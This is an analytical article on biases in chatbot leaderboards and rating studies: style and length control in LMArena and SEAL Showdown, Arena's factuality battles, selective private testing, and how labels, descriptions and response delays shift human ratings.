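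d = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

Dividing by the sum gives the same gap more weight when the answers are short. If A's answer has 40 tokens and B's has 20, d is 20/60, or 0.33. If they have 520 and 500, a difference few readers would notice, d is 20/1,020, or about 0.02.

The software then puts the four differences on a common scale. Call the results z₁ for length, z₂ for lists, z₃ for headers and z₄ for bold text. The probability that A wins is

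P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where

s = (a − b) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here a and b are the two models' strengths with style held equal. Each coefficient γ (gamma) measures how much a difference in one style feature changes the odds of winning. The coefficients are the same for every pair of models. If they were all zero, the formula would be the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

The software estimates the strengths and coefficients together by searching for the values that best predict the recorded votes. For each battle, it calculates a penalty,

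−[y × ln P + (1 − y) × ln(1 − P)]

where y is 1 if A won and 0 if B won. If the formula gave A an 80% chance, the penalty is 0.22 when A wins and 1.61 when B wins, so confident mistakes cost the most. The best values are those with the lowest average penalty.

The method can separate style from strength because the same models are compared many times, with answers of varying length. If A usually beats B when A's answer is longer and loses when it is shorter, γ₁ accounts for that pattern, and a − b accounts for any remaining advantage A has.

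Before LMSYS, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by Dubois and colleagues used a regression to correct for length in a test where an AI judge compares the answers. It measured length by the difference in tokens between the two answers without dividing by their total, so a 20-token gap counted the same for short and long answers.

### What the votes showed

The researchers ran the regression with all four features, with formatting only and with length only. These are the coefficients:

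| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest effect. If one unit on the common scale is one standard deviation, as is usual for this kind of rescaling, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival should win 56% of the votes between two equally strong models. That equals a lead of about 43 Elo points, more than the 37 points between second and tenth place in LMArena's sample ranking. An answer one standard deviation higher on each of the three formatting features should win just under 52%.

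The formatting coefficients were two to four times as large when the regression left out length. Answers with many lists and headers also tend to be long, so those larger coefficients included some of the effect of length. The length coefficient may likewise include some of the effect of useful information.

The next table shows how the adjustments changed some models' ranks. Models can share a rank when their scores are too close to separate.

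| Model | Unadjusted | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini fell by five places and Grok-2-mini by twelve, while Claude 3 Opus rose by six. Style therefore seems to explain part of the puzzle, though GPT-4o-mini still finished only one place below Claude 3 Opus. The post's summary says Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but in the results it stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on difficult prompts.

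Formatting could still matter for some models despite its small coefficients, because a feature's effect on a model's score depends on both its coefficient and how much the model differs from its opponents on that feature. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus up eight places, while adjusting for length alone moved it up two.

On difficult prompts, the changes were larger for some models. GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first with ChatGPT-4o-latest and a Gemini model.

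Style can change a ranking a great deal even if it predicts single votes poorly. In *chatbot arena analysis*, the blogger ascl1u tried to predict the winners of 140,000 battles from 11 basic text features, of which word count was the strongest. The features scored 0.656 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, and they explained about 4% of the variation. Most of what decides a single vote is unrelated to style or overall strength. Even a 40-point Elo lead, which gives the stronger model 56% of the votes, explains only about 1% of the variation in who wins.

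### How Arena uses style control now

Arena publishes rankings with and without style control for text, user-uploaded images, search and documents. In August 2025, the company made the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking, which has no style control, the default for search because style had different effects there. This implies that the style-controlled ranking was already the default for ordinary chat.

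In May 2026, Arena adjusted for two other biases by adding a term for each to the regression, as LMSYS had done for length. Arena had started turning 10% of its one-to-one chats into battles between two models. In these battles, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies.

### A worked example

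To see what the adjustment does, suppose systems A and B are compared in 1,000 battles. A's answer is longer in 800 and shorter in the other 200.

| A's answer | Battles | A's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 800 | 496 | 62% |
| Shorter | 200 | 84 | 42% |
| All battles | 1,000 | 580 | 58% |

The overall rate of 58% depends heavily on the battles in which A wrote more. If both rows count equally, A's win rate is

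(62% + 42%) / 2 = 52%

A therefore keeps a small lead, but most of its advantage has gone.

Style control gives almost the same answer. To keep the arithmetic short, let z be 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter. A win rate of 62% corresponds to s = 0.490, and 42% corresponds to s = −0.323, so

(a − b) + γ = 0.490

(a − b) − γ = −0.323

Half the sum of the two equations gives a − b = 0.083, and half their difference gives γ = 0.406. When the answers are equally long, z is 0 and A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−0.083)), or 52%. A's Elo lead over B falls from 56 points to about 14.

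We can't tell from the calculation why A did worse with shorter answers. Voters may have liked long answers whatever they contained. Or A may have written short answers when it had little to say, and lost because it left out something the visitor needed. The table would look the same in both cases. In the first case, 52% is the fairer measure of A's quality, but in the second, the adjustment lowers A's score for writing more useful answers in the other 800 battles.

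### Adjusting for loading time as well

SEAL Showdown, Scale AI's leaderboard, applies the same basic method to different features. It adjusts for differences between responses in token count, number of Markdown elements and loading time. Users compare responses mid-conversation, so Scale AI also adds a term for the model they were already talking to.

The company published rankings from September 2025 with each adjustment on its own and with all three together:

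| Model | Unadjusted | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest responses and fell the most when Scale AI adjusted for length. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost first place to GPT-5 Chat. OpenAI's o3 rose four places after the adjustment for formatting, because it often returned plain text through the interface that Scale AI used.

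An adjustment seems reasonable for o3. Scale AI chose not to instruct models to use Markdown, so some of the difference in formatting came from how it ran the test. A company building a product on o3 could add such an instruction, and would be wrong to conclude from the unadjusted ranking that the model's content was worse.

Adjusting for loading time is harder to justify. The adjustment moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second to seventh. Extended thinking lets a model work through a problem before it answers, which takes time but may also improve the answer. In Scale AI's direct comparisons, Claude models with extended thinking beat the same models without it on difficult prompts, though not consistently on easier ones. So the adjustment may remove some credit for better reasoning as well as any credit users give for the wait itself.

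The leaderboards also compare lengths differently. Scale AI uses the difference in tokens, which is 100 both for answers of 20 and 120 tokens and for answers of 2,000 and 2,100. LMSYS divides the difference by the two answers' combined length, which gives 0.71 for the first pair and 0.02 for the second. Neither method is obviously right, but they can penalise different models.

### A French arena's account of its own biases

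The French government has run a similar site for French speakers since October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues report in *compar:IA* (2026) that the site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026 and that about 89% of its data was in French. Visitors don't need an account and aren't paid.

The team that built the site believes that answers that are longer, more confident or more conversational, or that have more emojis, may win even when their information is no better. It also suspects that some visitors judge by length, tone or layout instead of reading both answers carefully. Termignon and colleagues do not estimate the size of these effects, so their account lists likely problems without showing that each one changed the ranking. They publish most of the data so that other researchers can investigate.

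*From Lists to Emojis* (2025) reports that human evaluators favour lists, bold text, links and emojis, as do GPT-4 and other automatic judges. LMSYS's style adjustment for the leaderboard covers four features, including lists and bold text but not links or emojis, so a model could use links and emojis to gain votes and the adjustment would not correct for them.

At first, the French site ran models with publicly available weights without any hidden instructions, while commercial models usually came with their developers' own. One model, Chocolatine, needed special instructions before it performed comparably to other models. The site has since made its practice more consistent, but its older votes may still underrate some open models. Controlling for length would not correct this, because poor instructions can make an answer worse in many ways.

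Termignon and colleagues also warn that people may behave differently on a comparison site than with an everyday chatbot. Visitors who want to test the models may type short, simple prompts instead of bringing real tasks. If so, the preference for long answers that researchers find there may not hold for someone who needs a quick answer at work.

### When length is part of the quality

The main objection to style control is that it may remove real quality. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working step by step makes an answer longer and may also make it more accurate. Its researchers acknowledged that their analysis could not separate these effects.

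Using a single coefficient for every prompt makes the problem worse. Someone who asks for a country's capital probably wants one word, while someone planning a month's travel may want several pages. If voters dislike length in the first case and reward it in the second, the coefficient will be an average that is too high for the question about the capital and too low for the travel plan. Arena treats search differently, which suggests that these differences matter in practice.

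The adjustment can also remove too little bias, because it doesn't account for confident wording or agreement with the user, both of which can raise ratings. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, explains that Arena's researchers added an adjustment for emotional tone in April 2025 because newer models seemed more expressive than older ones.

For these reasons, the adjusted and unadjusted rankings estimate different things. The unadjusted ranking estimates which model's answers people would choose as the models normally write them, while the adjusted ranking estimates which they would choose if the answers were equally long and had the same amount of formatting. A company that will show customers the answers unchanged and wants to know what they will like may care more about the unadjusted ranking. One that plans to limit every answer to 100 words may learn more from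 the adjusted ranking, though the model might lose useful content when it has to be brief.

A large gap between the two ranks still shows that a model's position depends on its style, which gives a buyer good reason to read some of its answers before choosing it. If the model ranks about the same either way, length and formatting are unlikely to explain its position, although something else might.

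### Checking the facts directly

In July 2026, Arena added a ranking that directly accounts for errors, as another way to deal with attractive answers that contain mistakes. The company argues that rewarding style is acceptable in itself, since communicating well is part of a chatbot's job, but that the greater danger is good presentation hiding errors.

AI agents extract factual claims from the two answers in a battle, search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins a "factuality battle". Arena then fits one set of strengths to both kinds of result. With a weight w on factuality, the software minimises

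(1 − w) × penalty for human votes + w × penalty for factuality battles

The usual weight is 25%. An answer with no checkable claims beats one with false claims and doesn't lose to one with true claims.

By the time of the launch, Arena had checked over two million claims. In ordinary chat, the average answer contained about five claims, and 87% of claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim, as would about three quarters of answers with ten. Errors probably cluster in difficult topics, which would lower both figures. Even so, a longer answer has more chances to include a false claim, while a voter may take the extra facts as a sign of thoroughness.

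Arena found only a weak positive relationship between models' preference scores and their factuality scores. A buyer can therefore learn little from votes about which model makes fewer factual errors. This result is clearer than a change in rank after style control because it is based on checks of the claims themselves.

The method is itself biased towards answers that make few claims. An answer with nine true claims and one false one would lose the factuality battle to an answer with a single true claim. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* concedes that most people would prefer the more informative answer unless the stakes were very high, which is why the company gives human votes most of the weight. The checks also cover only claims that can be verified on the web, so they would miss a poor argument built from true statements or a long answer that never gets to the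 point.

### Keeping the content fixed

LMSYS wanted to run randomised trials of length and formatting, which could answer the objection that long answers are simply better. Formatting is easier to test than length because researchers can take one answer, remove the formatting from its headings and bold text, and ask people to choose between the two versions. The words are the same, so a preference for the formatted version must come from the layout. If that version truly wins 55% of the time, a study would need about 780 independent votes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

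A preference for headings, like the preference for short paragraphs, would not bias a measure of reader satisfaction. The researchers could test whether layout biases judgements of accuracy by asking people to rate how accurate each version is.

It is hard to vary an answer's length without changing its content. Wu and Aji's experiment with deliberate errors included correct answers of about 100 and 50 words, and the Elo ratings from the crowd's votes imply that it would prefer the longer version 67% of the time. But GPT-4, which wrote the answers, could include more information in 100 words, so the preference may have been partly justified.

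A better test would use three versions of each answer:

- a short answer;
- the same answer with sentences that only repeat its points;
- the same answer with new, correct and relevant information, equal in length to the repetitive version.

If the repetitive version beat the short one in 54% of votes and the informative version beat the short one in 66%, extra words alone would account for four of the informative version's 16 percentage points above an even split. If the repetitive version instead lost to the short one, people would evidently dislike padding, and a leaderboard that subtracted credit for length would probably be removing credit for information.

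The results could also improve style control. A leaderboard could base its length coefficient on the effect of repetition measured in the experiment, instead of estimating it from ordinary votes, where the effects of length and information are mixed together. It would still need to test different kinds of prompt, because padding may annoy someone who asked when something happened more than someone who asked for an essay. Researchers would also have to check that the added sentences sounded natural, because voters might otherwise reject the padded answers for being badly written.

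### When developers aim for votes

Developers can also adapt a model to the leaderboard, and they have had data to help them. In March 2024, LMSYS published a policy of periodically releasing 20% of the site's votes, with the prompts, answers and model names (LMSYS, 2024). Model providers could ask for part of this data early. The data helps researchers study biases such as the preference for length, but developers can also use it to teach a model what voters like.

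Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, but a different version of the model had ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena. The developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators, who said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles, promised to add the public version and changed their rules to prevent similar confusion.

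Readers took the experimental model's rank as evidence about a different model, even though the votes for it may have been sincere. Optimising for votes also makes the rank a less reliable measure of other qualities, even when a company releases the same model it tested. A developer who adds friendly remarks and emojis can gain votes without making the model better at reasoning, and style control based on length, lists, headers and bold text would account for only some of the change.

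The episode drew attention to the site's private testing. According to Willison, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised Chatbot Arena for letting a few companies test several versions of a model before release and publish only the scores they liked. In the most extreme case it identified, Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Researchers at Cohere led the work, and a news report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, points out that Cohere makes its own models, which did not appear to rank very highly. Cohere therefore has an interest in the criticism, but that does not remove the statistical problem.

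Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the model hasn't improved. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, each in 1,000 battles against equally strong opponents. Each version should win 50% of its battles, but chance will spread the results, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The highest of the 27 results will typically be about two standard errors above the average, or about 53%. Luck alone therefore gives the company an average lead of about 22 Elo points over a company that tests only one equally good version.

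New votes can correct this. If the company releases the winning version and it goes through another 9,000 battles, the lucky results make up only a tenth of the total, and the expected lead falls to about two points. In September 2025, Arena began marking the score of an anonymously tested model as "preliminary" until the model had received enough votes after its public release.

Arena still defends testing before release, arguing in its FAQ that AI companies already try many versions in private and that testing them on the site lets the public influence which ones they develop further. This is a reasonable benefit for a company that wants to know what people like, but it also makes any bias in the votes more important. New votes will remove a lead that came from luck, but not one that came from a style voters prefer.

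Scale AI set stricter rules for SEAL Showdown, which ranks only publicly available models and displays each score for at least 30 days. Scale also promises not to share with outsiders the votes behind its rankings, or any similar data less than 60 days old. These rules make it harder for developers to select a lucky score or train on recent votes, but they prevent independent researchers from checking the ranking against the original data. Developers could still learn from other sources that people tend to choose longer answers.

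## What raters are told about the model

Ratings can depend not only on the length, tone and formatting of a chatbot's answer, but also on what people learn before they read it, such as the model's name, its rank on a leaderboard or whether a person wrote the text.

### Overselling and underselling the same model

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 US adults a chatbot to work with and varied what they told participants about it. The chatbot ran on one of six models, which included a weak, a medium-strength and a strong model from each of two families, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude.

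Before starting, participants saw a web page introducing either the model they were about to use or another from the same family. The page gave the model's name and release year, and scored its reasoning, speed and creativity from 1 to 4. The reasoning and creativity scores came from the model's rank on LMArena's leaderboards, so leaderboard votes helped to set participants' expectations.

The researchers paired each real model with each description in its family. A third of the participants saw an accurate description (the matched group), a third saw a stronger model's description (oversold) and a third saw a weaker model's (undersold). Everyone then used the chatbot to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny phrases from sets of initials.

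The table shows the average ratings before use. The intelligence scale is a competence rating, with items running from "incompetent" to "competent" and from "ignorant" to "knowledgeable".

| Group | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Matched | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The undersold group rated the chatbot's intelligence much lower than the matched group did, but the oversold group's ratings were not clearly higher than the matched group's. What people were told influenced frequent chatbot users about as much as people who rarely used chatbots.

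These averages understate the effect the page could have, because only two thirds of the oversold group saw the strongest model's page and only two thirds of the undersold group saw the weakest model's. If each step between pages had the same effect, the gap in intelligence ratings between the strongest and weakest pages would be about 1 point, instead of the 0.67 between the two groups.

The paper is inconsistent about when participants gave these ratings. In its description of the procedure, participants complete the first questionnaire before seeing the web page, in which case the page could not have caused the gap. In its results, the ratings come after the page. The second order is more likely, because randomly assigned groups would very rarely differ this much by chance.

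After the three tasks, the undersold group raised its ratings, the oversold group lowered them and the matched group lowered them slightly. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the gap between the undersold and oversold groups narrowed but did not close. However, they don't report each group's average after use or test the remaining difference, so the evidence that the gap narrowed is stronger than the evidence that it persisted. If a gap did remain, the description's effect was probably larger than the gap, because two thirds of the oversold group had used the weakest model in their family, while two thirds of the undersold group had used the strongest.

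### Prompts and the quality of the work

The groups also wrote different prompts, mainly on the task with the initials. Oversold participants sent more messages, which were shorter and closer together. Undersold participants wrote longer messages and more often built on the chatbot's suggestions. The phrases they submitted were less similar to the chatbot's wording, averaging 0.17 compared with 0.32 for the oversold group, on a scale where 1 means identical.

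Expectations may not explain all of this. The oversold group mostly had the weaker models, and someone whose chatbot keeps producing bad jokes may type "try again" whatever they have heard about it. The comparisons of prompts don't adjust for this difference in models. The task with the initials was the most open-ended of the three, but it also came last, so the experiment can't show whether descriptions matter more in open-ended work or later in a session.

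GPT-5 scored the quality of what people submitted. Each step up in the model people actually used raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step up in the model's description, from undersold to matched or from matched to oversold, raised it by 0.14, which could easily be due to chance. Morabito and colleagues take this to mean that the description did not affect quality. But with 162 people, the result is compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 0.38 per step, so high expectations could still improve quality by a useful amount.

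### Why impressions changed

To find out what made people change their minds, the researchers ran a separate regression for each of three possible predictors. They converted every measure to standard deviations, so that

change in impression = β × predictor + error

A β of 0.5 means that people one standard deviation higher on the predictor raised their rating by half a standard deviation more.

| Predictor | β for usefulness and ease of use | β for intelligence |
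|---|---|---|
| Quality of the submitted work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Gain in confidence about doing the tasks with the chatbot | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| How far the chatbot met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

With a single predictor, the square of β is the share of variation that the predictor explains. Met expectations therefore explain about 22% of the variation in one change and 25% in the other, while quality explains at most about 1%.

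The result for expectations is partly circular, because someone who says that a chatbot exceeded their expectations is close to saying that their opinion of it rose. Morabito and colleagues reply that participants answered the two sets of questions at different times and on different scales. That helps, but a good mood could still raise both answers. The result for confidence is less circular because it concerns the user's own ability, though a good mood could raise that too.

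The weak result for quality has other possible explanations. GPT-5's scores correlated at only 0.30 with the average scores from human judges, who agreed with each other no better, and noisy scores weaken any link with impressions. A person who expected excellent work and got it also had no reason to change their rating. So although the regressions suggest that a user's change of opinion is a poor guide to how good the work was, they don't show that people's final ratings ignored quality.

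### Whether this applies to leaderboards

Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to the votes behind public leaderboards, which they say measure expectation management "at least as much as the model itself". Their experiment doesn't support this for Chatbot Arena, where visitors see the models' names only after voting. Each participant in the experiment used only one model, thought they knew which it was, and rated it on a scale.

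Arena's visitors also have expectations, but mostly about chatbots in general. If these expectations make every chatbot seem weaker by the same amount, they don't affect the ranking, just as a penalty for answering the questions wouldn't. They can still change how often people vote "both are bad", and probably did in the votes that Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed.

The findings apply much better to ratings that users give inside a product, where the name is on the screen. There, the direction of the bias may depend on the question. The oversold group started with higher ratings of intelligence, but on the last task the undersold group was more likely to say that the chatbot had exceeded its expectations. A company that advertises modestly might therefore do badly on "How intelligent is it?" and well on "Did it meet your expectations?" The undersold group's better models may explain some of its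 satisfaction.

### Labels that say who wrote the text

Raters may also learn whether a text came from a person or an AI. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It’s AI* (2025), 846 people chose between a human answer and an AI answer to general questions, such as why bugs fly into lights. The human answers came from Quora and Stack Overflow, and the AI answers came from four language models. About half the participants, chosen at random, saw labels showing which answer was which.

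Participants chose the human answer 29% of the time without labels and 33% of the time with them. The labels therefore lowered the AI answers' rating by about 29 Elo points, but participants still chose the AI answer two thirds of the time, so the title exaggerates the change. If every choice were independent, the gap would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but each person made several choices, so the true figure is higher and the evidence is weaker.

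The researchers interpret the shift as a bias against AI, but a choice between two answers can't show whether the labels lowered people's opinion of the AI answer or raised their opinion of the human one. Suppose people would score the AI answer 5.0 and the human answer 4.5 without labels. Lowering the first score by 0.2 or raising the second by 0.2 would leave the same gap of 0.3, so people would make the same choices.

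*Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* also discusses an earlier experiment by Zhang and Gosline (2023), which could separate these effects because participants gave scores. About 1,200 people rated advertisements and campaign messages written by professionals, by ChatGPT or by the two together. Each person saw only one kind of text. Some knew its source, while others had been told nothing about AI or human writers. Knowing that a professional had written the text raised satisfaction by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale and the price people would pay by about 20%. Knowing that AI was involved made no clear difference. This suggests that people favoured text they knew a human had written but did not penalise AI.

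The bonus may have been for expertise, since people read on the label that the writers came from one of the world's best consulting firms. To check this, the researchers told a third group at the start that such experts, ChatGPT or both might have written what they were about to read. Ratings did not rise, but nobody in that group knew that a particular text was an expert's work, so the check doesn't rule out a bonus for expertise. The effect on satisfaction was also tiny, and ChatGPT's texts still did at least as well as the professionals'.

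Swapping the labels gives clearer evidence that the label itself affects ratings. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, tested rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive writing. Raters could not tell unlabelled AI texts from human ones, but they strongly preferred texts labelled as human, even when the label was wrong.

In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose AI-written literary passages 47.8% of the time when the authorship labels were correct and 61.5% of the time when they were reversed, a difference of 13.7 percentage points. The difference was 34.3 points when AI models judged the passages, so replacing human raters with AI judges would have made this bias worse.

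The 13.7 points are not directly comparable with the four-point shift for general questions. Reversing the labels gives the AI text a human label and removes that label from the human text, whereas the other experiment only added correct labels. The literary labels also named GPT-4 and the writer Queneau, so some people may have been choosing a known author. A reader may also reasonably care who wrote a poem, so the label biases the rating only if the rating is meant to measure the words alone.

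### The same tutor as human and AI

Labels could matter more in a conversation than on a finished text, because people also decide how to behave towards whoever they think is there. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) tested this with 27 computer science students, who each had two tutoring sessions by text chat. The same person tutored in both sessions, but the researchers told students that one tutor was human and the other was an AI, in counterbalanced order.

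| Scale (maximum score) | Median for "human" tutor | Median for "AI" tutor | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the student's autonomy (36) | 29 | 27 | 0.08 |
| Student's own sense of competence (12) | 10 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Connection with the tutor (24) | 19 | 16 | 0.04 |
| Enjoyment (12) | 11 | 10 | 0.05 |

Because the researchers made four comparisons, they required a p-value below 0.0125, and none of the results met it. The interviews give some support for the difference in connection. Eleven students questioned whether an AI could really care about or connect with them, and one asked why it typed "haha" when it wasn't laughing. But 13 students said the two tutors' feedback felt similar. The label may therefore affect how warm a tutor seems more than how useful its teaching seems, although the study did not ask students to rate the tutor's competence.

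The human label had disadvantages too. Five students felt more pressure with the supposed human, and one said that an AI wouldn't judge their mistakes. Some also chatted more casually with the "human" and gave the "AI" more direct and explicit requests. Such differences in writing could change a real chatbot's answers as well as its ratings.

Several students thought that the "human" tutor sounded like AI, and the researchers did not check whether students believed the labels, so the labels' real effect could be larger. The tutor also knew which role they were playing with the first ten students. Vu and colleagues then hid the role from the tutor and found no clear change in the tutor's language. Blinding only the raters would not have been enough here, because a tutor who knows the label may change their behaviour to match it.

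### Job titles

Companies also suggest a role for their chatbots by calling them assistants, coaches or doctors. These titles can influence raters before the chatbot has shown any knowledge, unlike the quiz roles behind the questioner effect.

Yanit (2025), in *When does the "assistant" heuristic work?*, compared titles for AI services in three experiments with about 300 people each. Participants read a short description of an AI service but did not use it. Within each experiment, the descriptions differed only in the title. All ratings were on seven-point scales.

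| Titles compared | Willingness to use, assistant | Willingness to use, higher title | Effect of higher title on perceived competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task assistant or task manager | 5.14 | 5.46 | +0.37 |
| Teaching assistant or teacher | 5.22 | 5.54 | +0.39 |
| Credit assistant or credit analyst | 5.02 | 4.63 | −0.20 |

The differences in willingness to use are small, at 0.25 standard deviations in the first two experiments and about 0.27 in the opposite direction in the third. A separate group had rated improving a credit score as the most critical task, meaning that it was more personal and riskier to fail at. Yanit concludes that people prefer a high-status AI for less critical tasks and an assistant for critical ones.

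The figures for competence combine two parts of Yanit's analysis: a direct effect of the title, and an effect through how humanlike the AI seemed. For the task manager, the title raised humanlikeness by 0.46 points, and each point of humanlikeness went with 0.40 points of competence, so the total is

0.19 + 0.46 × 0.40 = 0.37

In all three experiments, the direct effect could easily be due to chance, and only the indirect effect through humanlikeness was clear. This indirect effect is hard to interpret because participants rated humanlikeness and competence in the same questionnaire. Someone who found the service appealing may have rated both highly, which would be a halo effect.

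The reversal depends on one experiment with one pair of titles. A human credit analyst often works for a lender and judges whether people deserve a loan, while a credit assistant sounds like someone on the customer's side. Participants saw the analyst as riskier to use, so the analyst title may have backfired because of what it suggested about whose interests the AI served. The critical task was also only slightly more critical than teaching (5.44 versus 4.98 on the seven-point scale). A proper test of the theory would give the same two titles to an AI that does both a routine and a critical version of one task.

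People's beliefs about chatbots can also depend on whether language models are presented as machines, tools or companions. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, tested this with videos of less than five minutes. Among 470 participants, those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models, such as intentions or memory. The result held in a second experiment with 604 people, in which the machine video also made people less likely to rely on illogical answers. Because the videos were about language models in general, they should have little effect on a vote between two models, but they could distort a comparison between competence ratings from audiences that had heard different things about AI.

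### What blinding can and cannot remove

Blinding removes the influence of a model's name, rank, price and job title, as long as raters can't work out which model they are judging. It doesn't reduce the advantage an answer gets from being confident, flattering or very long, because those are features of the answer itself.

Morabito and colleagues acknowledge that raters may recognise a model from its output. The model might mention the company that made it, use a familiar phrase or refuse a request in a characteristic way. Arena's filter for visitors who try to find out a model's name won't catch a regular user who recognises one without asking. The risk may be greater on SEAL Showdown, where one of the two hidden models is the one the user chose and has just been talking to.

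Even occasional recognition could matter. Suppose that a famous model and an unknown one are equally good, and that 20% of voters recognise the famous model. If it wins 60% of their votes and half of everyone else's, its overall share is

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 50% = 52%

This gives it a lead of about 14 Elo points. A leaderboard's operators could estimate how often people recognise models by asking some voters, just after they vote, to guess which model wrote each answer. The guesses show recognition only if they are right more often than chance, because people may assume that the answer they liked came from their favourite company.

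Blinding can also be the wrong choice when real users will know the brand. A company may want to predict how satisfied its customers will be, and their expectations will be part of that. It can measure both effects by showing each model's answers under each name. Suppose that raters give these average scores on a seven-point scale:

| | Labelled as A | Labelled as B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by A | 5.6 | 5.0 |
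| Answers by B | 5.8 | 5.2 |

B's answers score 0.2 points higher than A's under either name, while A's name adds 0.6 points to any answer. With the true labels, A therefore leads by 0.4 points, although its answers are worse. For a company that will sell the chatbot under the company's own name, the 0.2-point difference is the relevant one. A company that will advertise the model's real name may get customer ratings closer to the 0.4-point lead for A, at least at first. Morabito and colleagues studied only one session, so their results can't show how long a good reputation raises a weaker model's ratings.

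## Delay, order, anchors and inconsistent raters

Even when the model's name is hidden, the same answer can get a different rating depending on how long raters wait for it, whether they see it before or after another answer, and how researchers ask them to rate it.

### Waiting for a reply

A chatbot may get better ratings if it replies more slowly, though software designers usually try to keep delays short. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 US adults use GPT-4o for three short tasks, such as inventing a slogan or advising a colleague who struggled to concentrate at home. The researchers randomly assigned each person a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds between sending a message and seeing the first words of the reply. The rest of the text appeared at the same speed for everyone. After the third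 task, participants rated the replies on seven qualities, each from 1 to 7.

Ratings of thoughtfulness averaged 5.76 after a two-second delay, 6.09 after nine seconds and 6.11 after 20. Ratings of usefulness rose from 6.19 at two seconds to 6.44 at nine. They were slightly lower at 20 seconds than at nine, but the 20-second group did not clearly differ from either of the others. The delay had no clear effect on ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding or trust, or on how well the replies met expectations.

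Nine seconds did better than two, but the experiment doesn't show that nine is the best delay. The result for usefulness is also fairly weak. Testing seven ratings makes it more likely that at least one will differ by chance, and a strict correction for this requires a p-value below about 0.007. Thoughtfulness just reaches that threshold, but usefulness, at 0.028, doesn't.

People wrote their own prompts, so their replies differed, but the same model wrote every reply, and people sent about the same number of prompts whatever the delay. Random assignment should have evened out most other differences, so the delay is the likely cause. One weakness is that the researchers excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. This rule allowed an overrun of 0.4 seconds in the fastest group but 4 seconds in the slowest, so it may have removed different kinds of people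 from each.

People often judge quality by apparent effort, and some participants did so here. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Another 45% said it made little or no difference, and 14% suspected a technical problem, mostly after the longest waits. Tan and colleagues also describe earlier research in which people sometimes rated identical AI-generated images higher after a longer wait. By contrast, people expect instant results from web search, and they tend to click on the page that loads faster even when the content is the same.

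The higher thoughtfulness ratings were a bias, because the software delayed the replies without improving them. When a model spends the time working on a hard question, a longer wait can be a fair sign of a better answer. This is also the difficulty with SEAL Showdown's adjustment for loading time.

The headline of NYU Tandon's *Faster Isn't Better*, a short notice about the experiment, refers to slower chatbots seeming "more intelligent". The questionnaire had no item on intelligence or competence. The closest item was on thoughtfulness, but a person can find a reply thoughtful without thinking the chatbot is intelligent.

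### Visible "thinking"

While users wait for a reply, many chatbots display text about what they are supposedly thinking. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested how this text affects ratings. They asked 234 people in the US to tell a chatbot about two personal problems, one to do with a habit and one with difficult feelings. GPT-4o wrote a short suggestion for each problem, following the same instructions for everyone.

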